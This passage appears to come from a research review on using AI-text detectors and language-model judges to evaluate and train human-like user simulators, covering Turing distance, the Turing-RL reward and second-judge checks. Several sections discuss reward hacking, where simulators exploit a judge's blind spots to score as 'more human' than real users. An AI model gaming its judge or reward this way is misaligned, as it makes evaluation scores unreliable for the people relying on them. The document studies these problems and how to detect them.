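Even at the accuracy measured on longer texts, about half of the accusations would be false. On short chats, the strict cutoff correctly classifies most people as human but misses four in five AI systems. Adam and colleagues recognize the risk of false accusations, and GPTZero changes "AI" and "mixed" verdicts to "human" when its confidence is low.

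An operator can improve accuracy by collecting more text before accusing anyone. Trokhymovych and colleagues average the scores of all of a user's messages and classify the user instead of each message. If four chats from the same account gave independent evidence, the sensitivity would double to 3.0, and the strict cutoff would catch 75 of the 100 AI systems while still flagging 99 people. The real gain would be smaller, because a person who writes like a language model in one chat probably does so in the others.

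## Can the verdicts be used to measure or train human-like models?

The verdicts can be used for both purposes if separate evidence shows that the judge can detect the differences that matter. If the judge often identifies the AI, the imitation is imperfect, but differences may remain even when it fails to do so. Training models against a judge has made them seem more human to people too, but the gains are modest and don't appear in every comparison.

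Most of this research is about user simulators. Developers use them to test and train AI assistants because real users are slow and expensive to recruit.

### A good imitation or a poor judge?

If a judge shown a real user and a simulated one picks the real one only half the time, the simulator seems to be a good imitation. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to 909 conversations in which paid workers got help from a chatbot with a maths problem or a document. The judge, GPT-4o, compares a conversation with a real user to one with a simulated user.

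A judge will score about 50% if the AI imitates people perfectly, but also if the judge has no ability to tell them apart. In Inverse Turing Bench, GPTZero was right on 89% of the pairs, so the AI witnesses were distinguishable from people even though GPT-4 was right on just 48%. In SimulatorArena, GPT-4o is both the judge and the simulated users, so any tendency to mistake its own writing for a person's would distort the result.

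Researchers can guard against this by first testing the judge on imitations it should detect. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They hid the user's last message in 1,000 real chats and had GPT-5 write the message that seemed most likely. GPT-5 Mini then rated the real and reconstructed messages separately, from 1 to 5, for brevity, informality and how gradually the user gave out information.

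Two pairs dropped out because of errors. In the other 998, the real message scored higher 63.2% of the time, the reconstruction scored higher 11.8% of the time, and the two tied 24.9% of the time. The judge's accuracy was 76% if each tie counts as half right. The judge can therefore detect GPT-5's imitations, but it could still give the top score on all three ratings to a short, casual message that made no sense.

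Jeong and colleagues also found a case in which the rating rose as the messages got worse. They *steered* the model Qwen 3.5 9B towards the user's role by changing its internal activations. Raising the steering strength from 0.1 to 0.4 at one layer raised the average rating from 1.9 to 3.6, but the messages became extremely short and mostly repeated the task description. The share of their words that appeared in the description in the same order rose from 30% to 71%.

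At strengths up to 0.3, people's ratings mostly agreed with those of the judge, GPT-5 Mini. Thirty participants rated 200 messages, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with the judge's, but only 0.44 for informality alone. At a strength of 0.3, people gave the messages an average of 3.3 for informality, while the judge gave them 1.5. So a judge can rank simulators in roughly the right order and still be wrong about one of the qualities it rates.

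A similarity score can also miss exaggerated behaviour. When the steered model played a student in maths tutoring, a judge's overall rating of its similarity to real students rose slightly, from 2.61 to 2.73. Yet the share of the model's messages that contained a mistake rose from 13% to 25%, compared with 10% for the real students.

### Turing distance

Dou and colleagues score a simulator by how far the judge's accuracy is from 50%. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, use the same measure and call it *Turing distance*:

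Turing distance = |*p* − 50|,

where *p* is the judge's accuracy in percent. The ideal value is 0 and the worst is 50. Both studies show every pair in both orders. If the judge picks the same position twice, they keep the verdict in which it was more confident.

A judge gives a distance of 20 whether it is right 70% of the time or fooled by the simulator 70% of the time. Dou and colleagues reason that accuracy well above or below 50% means real and simulated users differ noticeably. This makes sense if the goal is to reproduce how users behave, because a simulator that seems more human than real users is also unlike them.

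But a developer needs to know whether accuracy is above or below 50%. An accuracy of 70% suggests that something gives the simulator away. An accuracy of 30% suggests that the simulator exaggerates human traits, or that the judge has the wrong idea of how people write. On the persona pairs in Inverse Turing Bench, the human interrogators were right 39.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 59.0% of the time. These accuracies are almost equally far from 50%, at 10.1 and 9.0 points, but the AI usually fooled the people and usually failed to fool Opus 4.6.

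Kim and colleagues built their simulator to replay recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. It works from a list of what the user wanted and the conditions under which each request came up, so it can respond sensibly when a new agent acts differently from the recorded one. They compared it with three other designs, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge. The table shows the Turing distances.

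| Simulator | How it decides what to write | Single replies | Whole sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | Has a list of the user's goals | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| SWE-Interact | Plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| SWE-Together | Follows a script based on the user's recorded messages | 26.3 | 47.8 |
| SWE-WhatIf | Tracks the user's goals and copies their style | 19.7 | 24.7 |
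| SWE-WhatIf without the style instructions | Tracks the user's goals | 19.3 | 24.7 |

SWE-WhatIf has the lowest distances, but GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on it was still 19.7 percentage points from the 50% expected by chance. Luna either usually told SWE-WhatIf from the real users (69.7% accuracy) or usually mistook it for them (30.3%), and Kim and colleagues do not report which.

SWE-Together does much worse on whole sessions than on single replies. In 96% of its replays, it at least once let the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in. A judge that sees one reply at a time could easily miss this. The session scores are harder to interpret, though, because the agent in the replays had instructions to repeat actions that the real user had objected to. The judge may have reacted to the agent's behavior instead of the user's.

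Turing distance can't be negative, so chance tends to raise it. With 89 independent comparisons, even a perfect simulator would have an average distance of about 4. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the judge is correct 80% of the time for half of the users and 20% of the time for the other half, the distance is 0, although the simulator imitates neither group well.

Kim and colleagues also asked 16 programmers to judge simulations of themselves. The programmers said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. The sample is small, but the participants knew their own habits, which an outside judge has to infer from a few messages.

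### Turning a verdict into a reward

Wang and colleagues go further and train a simulator to get better verdicts. Turing-RL starts with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, which first learns to copy real users' replies. In the next stage, the model writes four candidate replies to the same conversation. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, compares each candidate with the real reply and gives a score *s* from 1, if it is sure of the real reply, to 7, if it is sure of the simulator's. A 4 means that it can't tell. The reward is

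*r* = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6.

The simulator therefore receives a reward of 0 for a score of 1, 0.50 for a 4, and 0.67 for a 5, 6 or 7. Training makes a candidate more likely if its reward is above the average of its group of four, and less likely if it is below. Suppose the four candidates score 2, 4, 5 and 7. Their rewards are 0.17, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67, with an average of 0.50. Training discourages the first candidate and encourages the last two equally. Without the cap at 5, the last would get 1.00 and training would encourage it most.

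Wang and colleagues added the cap to limit *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. If the judge rates a model's reply as far more human than a real person's, the model may be exploiting a weakness in the judge. The researchers saw this happen in preliminary experiments.

The cap limits but doesn't remove the incentive to score higher than the real user. A simulator that always scores 5 gets a third more reward than one that always scores 4, although 4 is the score for a perfect imitation. A reward that peaked at 4 would fit the goal of indistinguishability better. But when a real reply is odd or careless, the simulator would lose reward for writing something more typical of the same person.

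Replies also lose reward if they are much shorter or longer than the real reply. In chats, the penalty starts below 60% or above 140% of the real length. This should stop the simulator from winning by keeping every reply short.

### Do people agree with the judge?

Wang and colleagues tested the result on 360 people. Each participant read earlier messages from ten users and, for each user, chose which of two replies that user had written. The table shows how often participants chose the simulator's reply over the real one, with 95% intervals.

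| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying real replies only | 49% ± 6.1 | 41% ± 4.5 |
| Copying, then a reward for saying roughly what the user said | 50% ± 5.5 | 52% ± 4.9 |
| Copying, then Turing-RL | 57% ± 5.0 | 50% ± 5.1 |

Turing-RL increased the simulator's win rate by about 7 points in chats and 9 points on Reddit compared with copying alone. On Reddit, it did no better than the reward for similar content (*p* = 0.61). The other three differences between Turing-RL and the alternatives were significant before correction (*p* = 0.0095 to 0.044), but only the Reddit gain over copying remained significant after a standard correction for four comparisons.

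Turing-RL has the worst Turing distance of the three simulators in chats, at 7 compared with 1 and 0 for the others. People chose its replies significantly more often than the real users' replies, so it seems to have overshot the goal despite the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Wang and colleagues used as a second judge, also slightly favoured the simulator in chats, giving one version of Turing-RL an average score of 4.26, compared with 3.78 on Reddit.

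The distances of 1 and 0 may reflect the limits of the human judges more than the quality of the simulators. Wang and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.6 with the majority vote of about six people on 50 users from each dataset. In most conditions, Sonnet 4.6 identified the real reply at least as often as the people did. This suggests that the simpler simulators have flaws that people overlook. Both Sonnet 4.6 and the people found Turing-RL the hardest to tell from real users, so its advantage doesn't depend on people being poor judges.

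The comparison is imprecise because, with 50 users per condition, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 7 points. Sonnet 4.6 could also answer "cannot tell", and those cases did not count. On the other hand, majority voting should have helped the people wherever they were right more often than wrong. If each of six voters is right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 68% of the time when ties count as half.

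Majority voting lowers accuracy when people are usually wrong. In the chats with Turing-RL, individual participants were right 43% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, a majority of six would be right about 37% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 was about as accurate as the majority in this condition, but matching the majority was not a demanding test because the majority did badly.

### Trait scores as a reward

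Hasan and colleagues based their reward on the score from their 16 traits rather than on a direct verdict. They had eight models write 12,600 dialogues in which an invented patient talks to a doctor. GPT-5 rated each dialogue on the traits, and the formula turned the ratings into a score. For each patient, the researchers paired dialogues whose scores clearly differed, which produced 7,175 pairs. They then trained seven open models to make the higher-scoring dialogue in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely, a method called direct preference optimization.

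In the human evaluation, 69 participants each played a doctor and chatted with two AI patients at a time, then rated which one seemed more human. A trained version of Qwen2.5-14B had a win rate of 61.8%, compared with 53.6% for the same model before training and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Ties counted as half a win, and "likely" preferences counted as three-quarters of a win.

Every patient was a chatbot, so these win rates show only which one seemed more human. A model could win every comparison and still be easy to tell from a person. The rates also depend on the opponents, and GPT-4o-mini was a weak one.

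The improvement from training is uncertain too. If every comparison had been a plain win or loss, the 8.2-point gap would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. Partial wins make the standard error somewhat smaller, but probably not small enough to rule out chance. Hasan and colleagues also rate the models on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. The trained model's 37-point lead implies that it would beat the original in about 55% of direct comparisons.

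This reward let the researchers see which traits changed. Brevity, which has the largest weight, changed the most. The model's dialogues also became more uniform on several traits, including staying on topic and asking follow-up questions. Real patients presumably vary more, but a judge that reads one dialogue at a time can't detect a lack of variety.

Using the weights as a training reward causes another problem. Natural, idiomatic phrasing has a negative weight, which can help a classifier recognise the AI witnesses in the original chats. But a model trained on this reward would score higher by phrasing things less naturally, provided its other ratings didn't fall. The formula describes a correlation in existing text, which training can break.

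### What a second judge can check

Testing a model with a judge that wasn't used in its training can show whether it has learned to exploit the quirks of the training judge. Suppose training raises the model's win rate with the training judge by 20 points, of which 8 come from better imitation, 5 from a quirk of that judge, and 7 from a mistake that other language models share. A second language model would then show a gain of 15 points. The 5-point difference would reveal the quirk, but the 7 points from the shared mistake would still be counted as better imitation.

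The two judges in the Turing-RL study come from different developers, but Wang and colleagues gave both the same criteria and list of signs of AI writing. If those instructions leave out something important, both judges may miss it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may learn to exploit the training judge's blind spots, and they call for more research on where judges and people disagree.

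Judges from different companies can share a weakness even without shared instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both did only a little better than chance on the persona pairs in Inverse Turing Bench. Someone who used one to check the other would have concluded that the persona witnesses were nearly indistinguishable from people, but GPTZero's accuracy hardly fell on the same witnesses. A useful second judge therefore needs to work differently from the first. It is best chosen before training, and its scores are best kept out of training.

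People are the right judges for a chatbot meant to seem human to people. They are less suitable for checking whether a simulator behaves like real users, because they make some of the same mistakes as language models, such as taking casual spelling as a sign that the writer is human.

Researchers can check whether a simulator that stands in for users in tests of an AI assistant produces the same results as real users. Dou and colleagues compared the ratings assistants received based on simulated conversations with the ratings real users gave them. Giving the simulator a detailed user profile raised the correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. A profile that covered only writing style had little effect, so making a simulator's messages look more human may not make it more useful.

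*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) instead compared how often the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded at service tasks for real and simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users but 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when a leading general-purpose model played the user, probably because such models are too cooperative and explicit. With simulators trained for the purpose, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

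On SimulatorArena's conversations, the simulator that Phan and colleagues trained has a Turing distance 3.6 points lower than that of Claude Opus 5, the strongest model they compared it with. But a low Turing distance does not guarantee a realistic success rate, and a simulator that a judge could easily tell from a real user might still produce one. A simulator could also match the average success rate while making some tasks too easy and others too hard, which comparing the results task by task would reveal.
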